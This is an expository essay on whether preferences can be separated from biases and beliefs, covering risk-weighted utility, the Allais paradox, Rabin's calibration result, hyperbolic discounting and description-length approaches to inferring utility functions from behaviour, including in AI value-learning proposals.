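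We can tell Bob apart from Alice by offering them other bets. Give each of them $50 and the chance to buy a fair coin toss that could win them another $50. Bob would pay up to $12.50 for it. Alice would pay next to nothing, since the payment would leave her short of the bus fare and she has little use for the winnings. Buchak proves a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but with weaker axioms in place of independence. Under these axioms, a person's preferences determine her risk function as well as her probabilities and utilities.

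When a gamble has more than two outcomes, we climb from the worst to the best and weight each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far. In the Allais case, suppose that r(p) = p² and u($5 million) = 2, with nothing at 0 and a million at 1 as before:

- Sure million: 1
- Mixed gamble: r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.1) × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- 10% gamble: r(0.1) × 2 = 0.02
- 11% gamble: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121

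The person takes the sure million and the 10% gamble, as most people do. With the same utilities and r(p) = p, she would choose the mixed gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.09.

The difference arises because the value she places on an extra percentage point depends on the starting probability. Raising her chance of getting at least a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the value. Raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021, about a tenth as much. Under expected utility, the two improvements are equally valuable, but people with the Allais preferences value them differently.

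Wedrifid had objected to Freeman that the proper way of handling uncertainty is part of what a person values and need not be a simple sum. Buchak's formula makes this objection precise, but it keeps the attitude to risk separate from the utility function, where Wedrifid had included it. Buchak argues that this attitude is the person's way of pursuing what she wants when she can't be certain of getting it, rather than a belief or a desire for more or less risk. In either version, an observer who assumes that r(p) = p will record a bias in someone who may simply have a different r.

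Buchak holds that rational people can have different risk functions, just as they can have different utility functions. This strong claim depends on one of the replies to the sure-loss argument being right, because that argument applies to risk-weighted choosers too. The claim also counts some strange choosers as rational. If a woman's r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, she considers only the worst possible outcome. She would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with 999,999 chances in a million of $5 million and one chance of $999,999, because the gamble's worst outcome is a dollar less.

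Most of us would say something has gone wrong with her, but Buchak's rule allows her choices. It does exclude some others, since nobody who follows it would like a gamble better after we lowered the chance of a good result. To call her timidity a bias, we have to say how much caution is too much, and neither the weaker axioms nor the formula contains an answer.

### Nothing, and nothing with regret

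Some defenders of expected utility accept the Allais choices and keep the rule, arguing that we have described the outcomes badly. If ticket 1 wins, both the mixed gamble and the 10% gamble pay nothing. But a man who turned down a certain million and got nothing may regret it for years, while a man who lost on a long shot probably won't. So we should treat "nothing" and "nothing, with regret" as different outcomes. This move, which John Broome discusses in *Weighing Goods* (1991), removes the contradiction because the mixed gamble now contains an outcome that the other three don't, and we may give that outcome whatever utility we like.

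We can calculate how much regret the man needs. Suppose again that u($5 million) = 2. The mixed gamble is worth 0.89 + 0.2 = 1.09 before we count the regret, and it must be worth less than 1 afterward. Regret affects only one ticket in a hundred, so "nothing, with regret" must have a utility below −9, which makes it more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. If u($5 million) is only 1.2, a utility just below −1 is enough. The explanation is plausible for some people and far-fetched for others, but it doesn't break an axiom in either case.

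The difficulty is that the same method works on almost anything. Broome describes a traveller who prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle. The circle disappears if we treat staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains as different options. This seems quite a fair way to treat him, since only the second involves cowardice.

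The stamp collector who paid thirty cents to get back the stamp she started with can say that stamp A when she could have had B is a different thing from stamp A when she could have had C. Then her preferences don't run in a circle either. She is thirty cents poorer, but she got what she preferred at every step. If any difference can separate two outcomes, no pattern of choices breaks the axioms, and we can't use them to show that anybody is biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one of two worries about refining outcomes is that it makes the theory trivial.

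Broome therefore proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The traveller may meet this condition, if it is reasonable to care about avoiding cowardice. The stamp collector does not, unless she can explain why the stamp she turned down makes a difference to the one in her album.

Broome's limit restores the axioms' force, but only if we judge some preferences before applying the axioms. In the Allais case, we must first decide whether it is rational to find getting nothing worse when we could have had a million for certain, which is close to what Allais and his critics were arguing about. Broome accepts this consequence. He argues that reason constrains what we prefer, against the tradition from Hume that puts basic preferences beyond criticism. Freeman's test was attractive because it seemed to need no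 such judgements. Broome's limit requires someone to make them, and Eugine_Nier could ask the same question about that person's intuitions.

We might try to avoid this by letting the person decide, counting two outcomes as different whenever she cares about the difference. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed a theory like this, in which a person can care directly about what might have been. Getting nothing is then worse for her when she would otherwise have been guaranteed something, whether or not she feels any regret. This seems to describe many people more naturally than supposing they feel a regret nine times as bad as a million dollars is good.

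But it is hard to check. To find the utility of "nothing, having turned down a certain million", an observer has to see how she ranks it in other gambles, including gambles where the alternative is far worse than a certain million. In such a choice she hasn't turned down a certain million, so the outcome can't occur, yet completeness still requires her to have a preference about it. This is the encyclopedia's second worry, that refining the outcomes leaves people with preferences over impossible objects. We could ask her to imagine the choice, but her answer would be a stated preference, and no record of her behaviour could confirm it.

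### Small bets and large ones

If we settle on a description of the outcomes, the mathematics can be surprisingly strict. Most economic models describe the outcome of a bet as the person's total wealth afterwards. Using this description, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a result in 2000 about people who are cautious with small sums.

Suppose a woman would turn down a fair coin toss in which she would lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she was. Rabin showed that if she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down a fair toss in which she would lose $1,000 or gain any amount of money, however large. A gently curved utility function therefore can't account for her refusal of the first toss, even though it seems only modestly cautious.

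This is because expected utility can explain her refusal only if money matters less to her as she gets richer. Since she won't risk $100 to gain $110, the average dollar among the 110 she might win is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the average dollar among the 100 she might lose. So a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value over a stretch of $210. She would turn down the same bet at any level of wealth, so each further $210 takes away at least an eleventh of the remaining value. By the time she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. The value of extra dollars shrinks so quickly that even an infinite gain would add only a limited amount of utility, which is less than she would lose by losing $1,000.

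The result holds even if someone turns down the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. In a version Buchak quotes, a woman turns down a toss to lose $100 or gain $105 as long as she has less than $350,000. When she has $340,000, she must also turn down a toss to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670, which hardly anyone would do.

So if she refuses the small bet and accepts the large one, no utility function over total wealth can represent both choices, unless money starts to matter more to her as she gets richer. We can't explain her caution by an ordinary taste for security like Alice's.

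That still leaves several explanations. She may be making a mistake about the small bet, perhaps because she considers it on its own and forgets how little $100 matters next to everything she owns. Or she may follow a rule like Buchak's. If r(p) = p² and every dollar matters equally to her, the toss to lose $100 or gain $110 is worth −$47.50 to her, so she refuses it. But she would risk $1,000 on a fair toss for any prize over $3,000, at least if it were the only risk she faced.

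Rabin suspected instead that people dislike losses as such. For them, being $100 down on a bet is worse than merely having $100 less, so total wealth is the wrong way to describe the outcome. An economist can tell someone who refuses such a bet that the money buys the same things either way, and that taking every such bet offered would make her richer in the long run. That person may agree and still hate losing the $100.

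## Can preferences be told apart from beliefs about an uncertain future?

In the gambles so far, everybody knew the odds. Outside a lottery, people have to guess them, so an observer who wants to learn a person's utilities from her choices has to guess her beliefs and utilities together. Freeman raised this difficulty in the 2011 exchange. If a man who might want groceries walks north when the store is to the south, we can't conclude that he doesn't want them, because he may be wrong about where the store is.

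Freeman separated preferences from beliefs by breaking each want into a belief and a more basic want. "I want to go north" may combine a belief that the store is north with a want to go to the store, which may in turn combine a belief that the store sells food with a want for food. Freeman would continue until no beliefs were left, and in this example ended with a wish to eat something interesting today.

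Another participant had taken up scuba diving after a pay rise, and now wanted to lose weight and no longer liked certain foods. Freeman called the new diet a plan, because if the effects of different foods magically changed, the diet would probably change too, so that it still supported the diving. This suggests that we can unpack a want by imagining the person with a different belief and asking whether she would still have the want.

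Freeman also claimed that "if a preference changes, then it wasn't a preference". When Peterdjones asked whether preferences must last from birth to death, Freeman limited the claim to changes that come from reasoning or reflection. Under this definition, a baby who wishes for milk can grow into an adult with other wishes, but a want that someone can argue us out of must have contained a belief. Peterdjones called the definition arbitrary.

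Some apparent changes in preference are well described as changes in belief. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper about how people learn their own tastes, gives the example of one author who expected to dislike celeriac, tried it, and liked it. She had always wanted tasty food but was wrong about what was tasty. If she had instead disliked the first nine helpings and enjoyed the tenth, it would be at least as natural to say that her taste had changed. Her shopping might look much the same in both cases, with no celeriac for years and then plenty of it, but only in the first case would avoiding it have been a mistake.

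We can also unpack a preference too far. One commenter suggested stopping at the experience of drinking coffee, rather than going on to a desire for pleasant sensations, because the pleasure is what makes liking coffee a preference.

### Two explanations of the same choices

A change in beliefs can exactly offset a change in utilities. Suppose a woman is choosing between a museum and a picnic without knowing whether it will rain. Two observers explain her choice as follows.

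| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Her probabilities of rain and sun | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Utility of the museum in rain and in sun | 10 and 4 | 6.25 and 10 |
| Utility of the picnic in rain and in sun | 2 and 9 | 1.25 and 22.5 |
| Expected utility of the museum | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Expected utility of the picnic | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 |

The first observer thinks she has no idea whether it will rain and likes the museum best when it does. The second thinks she expects rain but would value both outings more in the sun. Both predict that she will go to the museum.

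The second observer's figures are the first's with the probability of rain multiplied by 1.6 and every utility in rain divided by 1.6, and the same done for sun with 0.4. Each probability times its utility stays the same, so every possible outing keeps its score, and no choice between outings can show which observer is right. Any other positive factors would also work, provided the new probabilities add up to 1.

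Economists call the ways the world might turn out "states", and utilities that vary with them "state-dependent". Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that with such utilities, observation can't uniquely separate tastes from beliefs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined the problem in detail in 1990. If a person's choices fit expected utility with one set of probabilities, they fit equally well with any other set that rules out the same states, as long as we can adjust the utilities in each state.

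Giving her new information may not settle the matter. Suppose she hears a forecast of rain from a station that predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. Her probability of rain rises to 75% on the first observer's figures and to 92% on the second's. But on both sets of figures the museum is now worth about 2.27 times as much as the picnic, so the observers still predict the same choices.

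*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on LessWrong, asks why we should represent preferences by probabilities and utilities. It points out that the independence axiom lets us value each possible world separately and then take a weighted average. We can predict the woman's outings from the products in the table alone, such as the museum's 5 and 2, without knowing how much of the 5 comes from belief. But we need to split the products to say that she is wrong about something, because a product of 5 can't be true or false. Once we split it, we might find that she believes rain is 80% likely, which may be a mistake in a town where it rains every other day.

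### Prizes that are worth the same in every state

The usual way to restore a unique answer is to assume that some prizes are worth the same whatever happens. Suppose that gaining $10 adds as much utility for the woman in rain as in sun. We offer her a choice between $10 if it rains and $10 if it doesn't. If she considers rain and sun equally likely, she won't mind which bet she gets, but if she considers rain 80% likely, she will bet on rain. If she doesn't mind, the second observer could explain this only by saying that $10 is worth four times as much to her in the sun, which the assumption rules out. So the two factors must be equal, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, both factors are 1.

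The best argument for the assumption is how strange the alternatives can be. The man walking north might know that the store is almost certainly to the south, but value groceries twenty times as much if it is to the north. That would explain why he walks north. If a passer-by tells him that the store is to the south and he turns round, we can reject the idea that he only wanted a walk to the north. But we can't reject the strange explanation this way, because it also predicts that he would turn round. We reject it because we think groceries are worth about the same to him wherever the store is.

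In other cases the assumption misleads observers. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann described one such case to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory depended on the assumption. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. Suppose he correctly gives her an even chance of surviving, but $100 would be worth twice as much to him if she lived. He would rather bet on her survival than on her death. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will infer that he puts her chances at two in three, and would then wrongly accuse him of wishful thinking.

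Even when money seems a safe choice of prize, the beliefs we infer from someone's bets can depend on the currency. Schervish and his co-authors showed this with an example using dollars and yen, which we can simplify to two states. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 200 in the second. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. If dollars are worth the same to her in both states, she must consider the states equally likely. But given the exchange rates, she is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. If yen are worth the same to her in both states, and each extra yen counts equally, she must think the first state is twice as likely as the second. Her bets are consistent with either assumption about what she values, but the two assumptions can't both be true.

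An observer could get more evidence by asking the woman how likely she thinks rain is, or could assume that someone who has lived in the town for years knows how often it rains. Freeman hoped to set the difficulty aside by assuming, for a discussion about morality, that people have true beliefs. This assumption determines the woman's utilities, but an observer who makes it will never find that her beliefs are wrong.

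### Waiting for a reward that may vanish

Delay makes it harder to tell preferences from beliefs. A woman who takes $100 today over $110 in four weeks may doubt that the $110 will arrive, or she may care less about money that comes later. In either case, we can describe her choice with a discount function, which gives the fraction of its value a reward keeps after a delay of t. The traditional version is exponential discounting, in which the reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value each week.

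In an email about designing an AI that serves people, *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, Freeman (2007) noted that a discount function like this could make the AI keep putting off helping them. Suppose it discounts utility at 10% a year, the economy grows at 20%, and a unit of utility always costs a dollar. A dollar invested for a year then buys 1.2 units, worth about 1.09 today, so the AI does better by waiting. The same is true the next year, so people get nothing until circumstances change. Freeman suggested that the AI should probably guess how to discount time while it guesses people's utilities. It would then have to infer wants, beliefs and patience from the same behaviour.

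Beliefs alone can produce exponential discounting. Suppose a promised reward has a fixed chance of vanishing in each short stretch of time, because the payer might go bankrupt or a competing animal might eat the food. This rate of loss is called the hazard rate, λ, and the chance that the reward is still there after a delay t is e^(−λt). Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that if this chance is 60%, the promise should be worth 60% as much as the same reward now.

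People seldom know the hazard rate, however. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what they should do when they don't. Suppose a person thinks that low rates are more likely than high ones, with probabilities that follow an exponential distribution with mean k. To find the reward's overall chance of survival, we average e^(−λt) over all the possible rates, weighting each by its probability density, (1/k)e^(−λ/k):

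∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount curve. It falls steeply at first, then flattens because a reward that has survived a long time probably has a low hazard rate. After a wait of t, the expected rate has dropped from k to k/(1 + kt).

The shape can reverse a choice. If k is 0.05 per week, $110 in four weeks is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, so the woman takes $100 today. If both payments are postponed by 26 weeks, the $100 is worth about $43.50 and the $110 is worth $44, so she waits for the larger sum. An exponential discounter would never switch, because the extra four weeks always reduce the payment's value by the same fraction.

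Psychologists have found this pattern in many people, and it has at least three explanations. It may be a bias, if she plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes, against her better judgement. It may be a preference, if she gives special weight to the present and stands by that on reflection. Or she may believe that promised rewards sometimes vanish at a rate she doesn't know, in which case her choices maximize expected value.

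In principle, we could tell the belief from the other two by waiting. Suppose 26 weeks pass and both promises still stand. If she discounts only because of an unknown hazard rate, she has learned that these promises are fairly safe, and her expected rate has fallen from 5% to about 2.2% a week. The $110 is now worth about $101 to her, so she sticks to her plan. If she applies the original curve afresh each day, she changes her mind and takes the $100. So a reversal between two questions asked on the same day doesn't show that she will break her own plans.

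Another approach is to remove the doubt about whether the payments will be made. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat a promise's lack of credibility as a source of discounting in addition to pure time preference, which is caring less about something just because it is later. If pure time preference changed with the delay, people would discount hyperbolically even when everyone agreed that the payments were guaranteed. This approach is difficult in practice because an experimenter can't make people believe a guarantee, even a real one.

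### Making the present uncertain

In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty. Since they couldn't make the future completely certain, they made the present uncertain instead. They divided people into six groups and offered each group a choice between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, in Dutch guilders. Two groups were told that the payment was certain, two that they had a 90% chance of getting it, and two that they had a 50% chance. The table gives the share of each group that chose the smaller payment.

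| | Certain | 90% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now, or 110 in 4 weeks | 82% | 54% | 39% |
| 100 in 26 weeks, or 110 in 30 weeks | 37% | 25% | 33% |
| Difference | 45 points | 29 points | 6 points |

People strongly favoured the immediate payment when both payments were certain, but most were willing to wait when each had only a 50% chance of arriving. With those odds, it hardly mattered whether the earlier payment was immediate. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman replicated the finding in 2005.

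This is a problem for the view that people just have a taste for getting money now, because halving the chances of both payments should then halve the value of both and leave their ranking unchanged. Sozou's explanation has the same problem, because a person who maximises expected value would also rank the two payments as before.

The economist Yoram Halevy explained the results in 2008 by combining a belief with an attitude to risk. People believe that only the present is certain, and they give certainty extra weight, as most people do in the Allais case. Halevy's model transforms probabilities with a function that does the same job as Buchak's risk function r. We can see how it works by supposing that a promised payment has a 1% chance of vanishing each week, that the person has no other reason for impatience, and that r(p) = p/(3 − 2p):

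- 100 guilders now are worth 100 to her, and 110 in four weeks, with a 96% chance of arriving, are worth about 98. She takes the money now.
- 100 guilders in 26 weeks are worth about 52.7, and 110 in 30 weeks about 53.5. She waits.
- If the experimenter halves the chances in the first choice, the payments are worth 25 and about 25.9. She waits here too.

The risk function r(p) = p² from the Allais example would not reproduce these results, because it reduces the value by the same proportion for every four weeks of delay.

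On this account, someone who takes the 100 guilders needn't care less about next month. She may have a slight doubt about the promise and a strong dislike of uncertainty. Whether that dislike is a preference or a bias remains open, and Buchak and the defenders of expected utility would disagree about it. The experiment's results might also arise because people who hear about a 50% chance pay less attention to the dates. In later experiments, some people's choices between earlier and later payments did not fit Halevy's kind of probability weighting.

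Halevy had also argued that the connection runs in both directions, so that people who are most impatient about the present and believe that only the present is certain must overweight certainty. A correction to the paper, *Strotz meets Allais*, showed that this does not follow in general, though it does if the pattern of impatience is the same whatever units we use to measure time. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019) worked out exactly when each pattern implies the other in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*. So an observer who sees only that a woman is especially impatient about the present can't infer how she would treat a sure thing in a lottery, even after assuming that she distrusts every promise about the future.

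## How can a utility function compress a record of behaviour?

In the 2011 exchange, Freeman treated a utility function as a description of a person and proposed to judge it by whether it compresses observations of that person's behaviour. We can calculate how much a description compresses a record.

Suppose an observer has watched a woman make 1,000 choices, each between two options, and wants to send the record to a colleague who already knows what the options were. The simplest message uses one bit, a 0 or a 1, for each choice, so it takes 1,000 bits. The observer can shorten the message by sending a model that predicts her choices, followed by corrections to the model's errors. The description length is the number of bits for the model plus the number of bits for the corrections.

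The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can compute this length. It also depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every record.

### A record of 1,000 choices

Suppose the observer's model is a utility function that scores each of twenty features of an outcome from 0 to 1,023. Each score takes ten bits, so the function takes 200 bits. It predicts 900 of the choices and gets 100 wrong, and the colleague needs to know which choices it gets wrong.

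An efficient code uses fewer bits for common events than for rare ones. An event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which can be a fraction because one codeword can cover many choices. If the function correctly predicts 90% of 1,000 choices, each correct prediction takes about 0.152 bits and each error about 3.32. The correct predictions then take 137 bits in total and the errors 332, which makes 469. Describing the function takes another 200 bits, so the whole message is 669 bits long.

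The observer now notices that in many of the errors, the woman kept whatever option was already in place. The rule "sticks with defaults" takes 30 bits to state and raises the accuracy to 95%.

| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Utility function, 90% right | 200 | 469 | 669 |
| Utility function and default rule, 95% right | 230 | 286 | 516 |
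| A worse utility function, 70% right | 200 | 881 | 1,081 |

The rule adds 30 bits to the message and saves 183. The function in the last row predicts better than a coin toss, but using it makes the message longer than the plain record, so by this measure it isn't worth sending to the colleague.

The result also depends on how long the observer has been watching. The function and the rule together take 230 bits to write down and save about 0.71 bits per choice, so they shorten the description only after about 320 choices. With 100 choices, the plain record would be shorter. The woman would have the same goals, but the observer wouldn't yet have enough evidence to justify writing them down.

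### Goals and quirks as separate parts

Peterdjones objected that a description of Freeman would include Freeman's biases. The woman's 516-bit description does include her habit of keeping defaults, but the habit isn't in her utility function. This suggests the strongest form of the compression view, in which the best description of a person has separate parts for goals, beliefs and quirks, and the utility function is only the part for goals. A bias is then something the best description has to include, but not as one of the person's goals.

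The shortest description keeps goals and quirks apart because they account for different patterns in her behaviour. A goal explains why her actions change when her circumstances do. If she wants groceries, she walks north when she thinks the store is north and south when she thinks it is south, and one entry covers both. A quirk stays the same whatever she is after, so if she keeps the default pension, phone tariff and printer setting, one rule covers all three choices. The observer could instead write the habit into the utility function by giving every feature two scores, one for when it is the default and one for when it isn't, but that would add 200 bits, whereas the rule adds 30.

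A shorter way to encode the habit is to list "being the default" as a twenty-first feature that she values. This might take no more bits than the rule, in which case we couldn't tell from description length alone whether the habit is a bias or a preference.

The compression view explains why the bird survey couldn't settle what the shoppers wanted. Each shopper gave only one answer, which leaves almost nothing to compress, so "she fails to multiply" and "she pays for the satisfaction of helping" fit it equally well. Only a long record of one person's choices could show that the wrong description's predictions are repeatedly wrong.

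### Dennett's rows of dots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used compression to answer a different question, whether beliefs and desires are real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with six printed frames of 900 dots each. Dennett made every frame from the same stripes, ten black dots followed by ten white ones along each row, and then added random noise, more to some frames than to others.

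Sending any of the frames dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the clearest frame, we can send far less by describing the stripes and listing the few dots that break the pattern. In the noisiest frame, the exceptions have wiped out the stripes, so describing the stripes first only makes the message longer. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition, on which a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

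A poor way of listing the exceptions can hide a pattern that passes Dennett's test. Naming one dot out of 900 takes nearly ten bits, so listing exceptions by position saves bits only if there are fewer than about 90 of them. If a quarter of the dots were wrong, the list would take some 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 needed to record every dot. The code we used for the woman's choices would need only about 730, plus a few more to describe the stripes, so the stripes in such a frame pass the test.

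Dennett also points out that naming a frame "F" and sending only the name doesn't compress it, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. For the same reason, calling Ann's record of behaviour "the sort of thing Ann does" doesn't compress it.

Desires and beliefs pass the test easily. If we throw a brick at a man, we can predict he will duck, because we assume he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. To predict the same thing from physics, we would have to follow the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. Dennett thinks people's desires are real because talking about them makes behaviour so much easier to predict.

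Dennett's account differs from Freeman's when two descriptions compete. In his example, Jones and Brown both bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that it takes far less work to use and earns him just as much money. Dennett counts both patterns as real and thinks the choice depends on how much calculation we can do and how dangerous an error would be. Description length instead uses a fixed rule, under which an extra bit in the model is justified if it saves more than one bit in the data. By this measure, the default rule belongs in the woman's description even if an observer in a hurry would leave it out.

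In one of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts are compact and predict her behaviour well over the years, though each is sometimes wrong. Brown's account predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute the failure to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs, or which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise.

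A defender of the compression view could reply that one account must be shorter unless the two are exactly equal, but this reply works only when the difference is large. If Brown's account is three bits shorter, a different programming language might make Jones's shorter, and nobody would want Ella's state of mind to depend on the choice of language.

### Simple explanations as likely explanations

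*UCaRtMaAI paper* (Freeman, 2007) answers questions about "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence", a design for an AI that would look for such descriptions automatically. The AI considers many possible explanations of people's behaviour, each covering everybody's goals and beliefs at once. Before looking at the evidence, it gives each explanation a probability according to a "speed prior", which favours programs that are short and quick to run. It then gives the most weight to the simplest explanations that fit what people have done.

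Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, asked what such an AI would do if a man told it to "please get an apple for me". What the man wants when he says this depends on what he expects the AI to do, which depends on what he thinks the AI thinks he expects, and so on. Freeman answered that each explanation contains a guess about the man's beliefs, including those about the AI, and that any further layers must fit inside that guess. Since simple guesses do better, the layers can't go on for ever.

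Dai also pointed out that utilities have no natural zero or unit, so there is no obvious way to average those of different people. Freeman's design limits the problem by making every utility a whole number in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1,023, so most doubled or shifted versions of a person's utilities don't fit. The AI can then average different people's numbers, but one person's 1,023 may not mean as much as another's.

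Freeman could not say whether the AI would buy the apple or pick it, because that depends on how the man has behaved before, and nobody could run the algorithm by hand. In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2007) complained of not finding a clear explanation of how the AI would get from behaviour to utility functions, though Peter had not read the source code. Peter still thought an AI that could infer most of people's utility functions would probably handle Pascal's wager better than people do. This assumes that the inference would leave out people's mistakes about tiny probabilities, and how it would do so is what most needs explaining.

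A more explicit method came from Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. Oesterheld imagines a simple physical world, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and asks what some object in it wants. The score for a utility function u comes from Bayes' rule:

P(u | object) = P(object | u) × P(u) ÷ P(object)

P(u) is larger for functions that take fewer symbols to write down. P(object | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this object. If most objects would serve u about equally well, this probability is small for each of them. So we don't conclude that an animal wants to increase disorder just because its behaviour increases disorder, since disorder increases almost everywhere, with or without the animal.

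This is the same calculation as description length, in a different form. If a model of n bits has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the 200-bit utility function has a prior of 2⁻²⁰⁰. It gives the woman's 1,000 choices a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, so the product is about 2⁻⁶⁶⁹, which corresponds to a description length of 669 bits. The description with the default rule is 153 bits shorter, which makes it about 10⁴⁶ times as probable. These odds depend entirely on the assumption that shorter descriptions are more likely to be true.

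In a purely physical world there is only the object, and its "true intentions" do not really exist, so Oesterheld does not claim that the method discovers anyone's hidden goals. The method defines an object's welfare as an average over all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, rather than choosing one function. Nobody could carry out the calculation, since it involves every possible function and a simplicity measure that no computer can work out. It also needs an agreed theory of rational choice to predict what a roughly rational chooser would pick, so the dispute about the "proper way" to handle uncertainty would have to be settled first.

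### Testing for goals in small worlds

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison computable by using a very small world. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and they describe its path in two ways. In the "device" description, the triangle has reflexes, so its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. In the "agent" description, it is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. They compare how probable each kind of description makes the path, averaging over all possible reflexes for the device and over all goals and error rates for the agent.

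We can turn their results into bits. A plain record takes two bits for each move, because there are four directions.

| Path | Plain record | Described by reflexes | Described by a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 moves | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 moves | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Moving at random for 100 moves | 200 | 204 | 208 |

Describing the circling with a goal takes more bits than the plain record. A goal is the best description of the trip to the blue balloon, even though the trip took longer than the shortest route of 36 moves. So a goal can compress behaviour that pursues it rather badly, which must be true for the compression view to apply to people. Neither description compresses the random path.

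Orseau and colleagues also tried a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing this path took about 133 bits with a single fixed goal, 93 with reflexes, and 44 with a goal that could change with a small penalty. In 2011, Freeman similarly preferred descriptions in which a person's preferences stay the same, because these tend to be simpler, but accepted preferences that changed over time if the person's behaviour required it.

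Their test compares complete descriptions of behaviour, so it treats the triangle as having either reflexes or a goal. The woman who keeps her defaults has both a habit and a goal. The goal description could account for her habit only through its error rate, but that rate assumes errors are random, and hers go in one direction.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. They assume that it chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × the move's expected utility). When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese. They choose the β that best fits the mouse's behaviour, so a mouse that sometimes goes the wrong way can still count as wanting cheese.

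Using natural logarithms, a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a perfect mouse scores 0.69. In bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1, which is the number of bits a message recording the mouse's choices would save per choice. The woman's utility function, at 90%, would score 0.53 bits. Doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

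The score doesn't penalise long goals. MacDermott and colleagues explain that, without some restriction on goals, we can always invent a utility function that gives a high value to exactly what someone did, and it will fit perfectly. They avoid this by defining goals over results, such as who ends up with the cheese, rather than over actions. They note that another approach would be to penalise complicated utility functions, as description length does.

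One of their findings shows that a good fit can mislead anyone trying to infer values from it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as well with the utility function "wants cheese" as one that always finds it, because the best-fitting β can be negative. They mention that such mice could be given a negative score, but they chose the simpler version.

The other finding comes from a grid in which a program had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The goal ranged from one square to four, and each program behaved optimally for its goal. As the goal grew, it predicted the behaviour less well, because more ways of moving would have reached it. A narrower goal, covering only the nearest squares, predicted the behaviour better. An observer who trusted the score would conclude that the program didn't value the more distant squares, when it just had no reason to go there. Putting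 a wall in front of the nearest squares would have tested whether the program valued the others.

### How well utility functions fit people

These tests involved no people, but economists have long studied a weaker question about people's choices, which is whether any utility function at all could account for them. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested this with 1,182 adults from a large panel of Dutch households. Each adult made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next, so a person's choices could contradict one another.

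The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function fits every decision. The average was 0.88, which means that budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions between people's decisions. Among people with similar incomes and education, those who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth on average.

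This is good evidence that most people's choices have a structure that a utility function could capture. It doesn't show that the function would be short, or that it would leave out their mistakes. Someone who puts the whole budget in the first account every time gets a perfect score, because "wants as much as possible in the first account" fits all 25 decisions. If the second account pays more at the same odds, this looks much more like a failure to read the screen than a preference for the first account.

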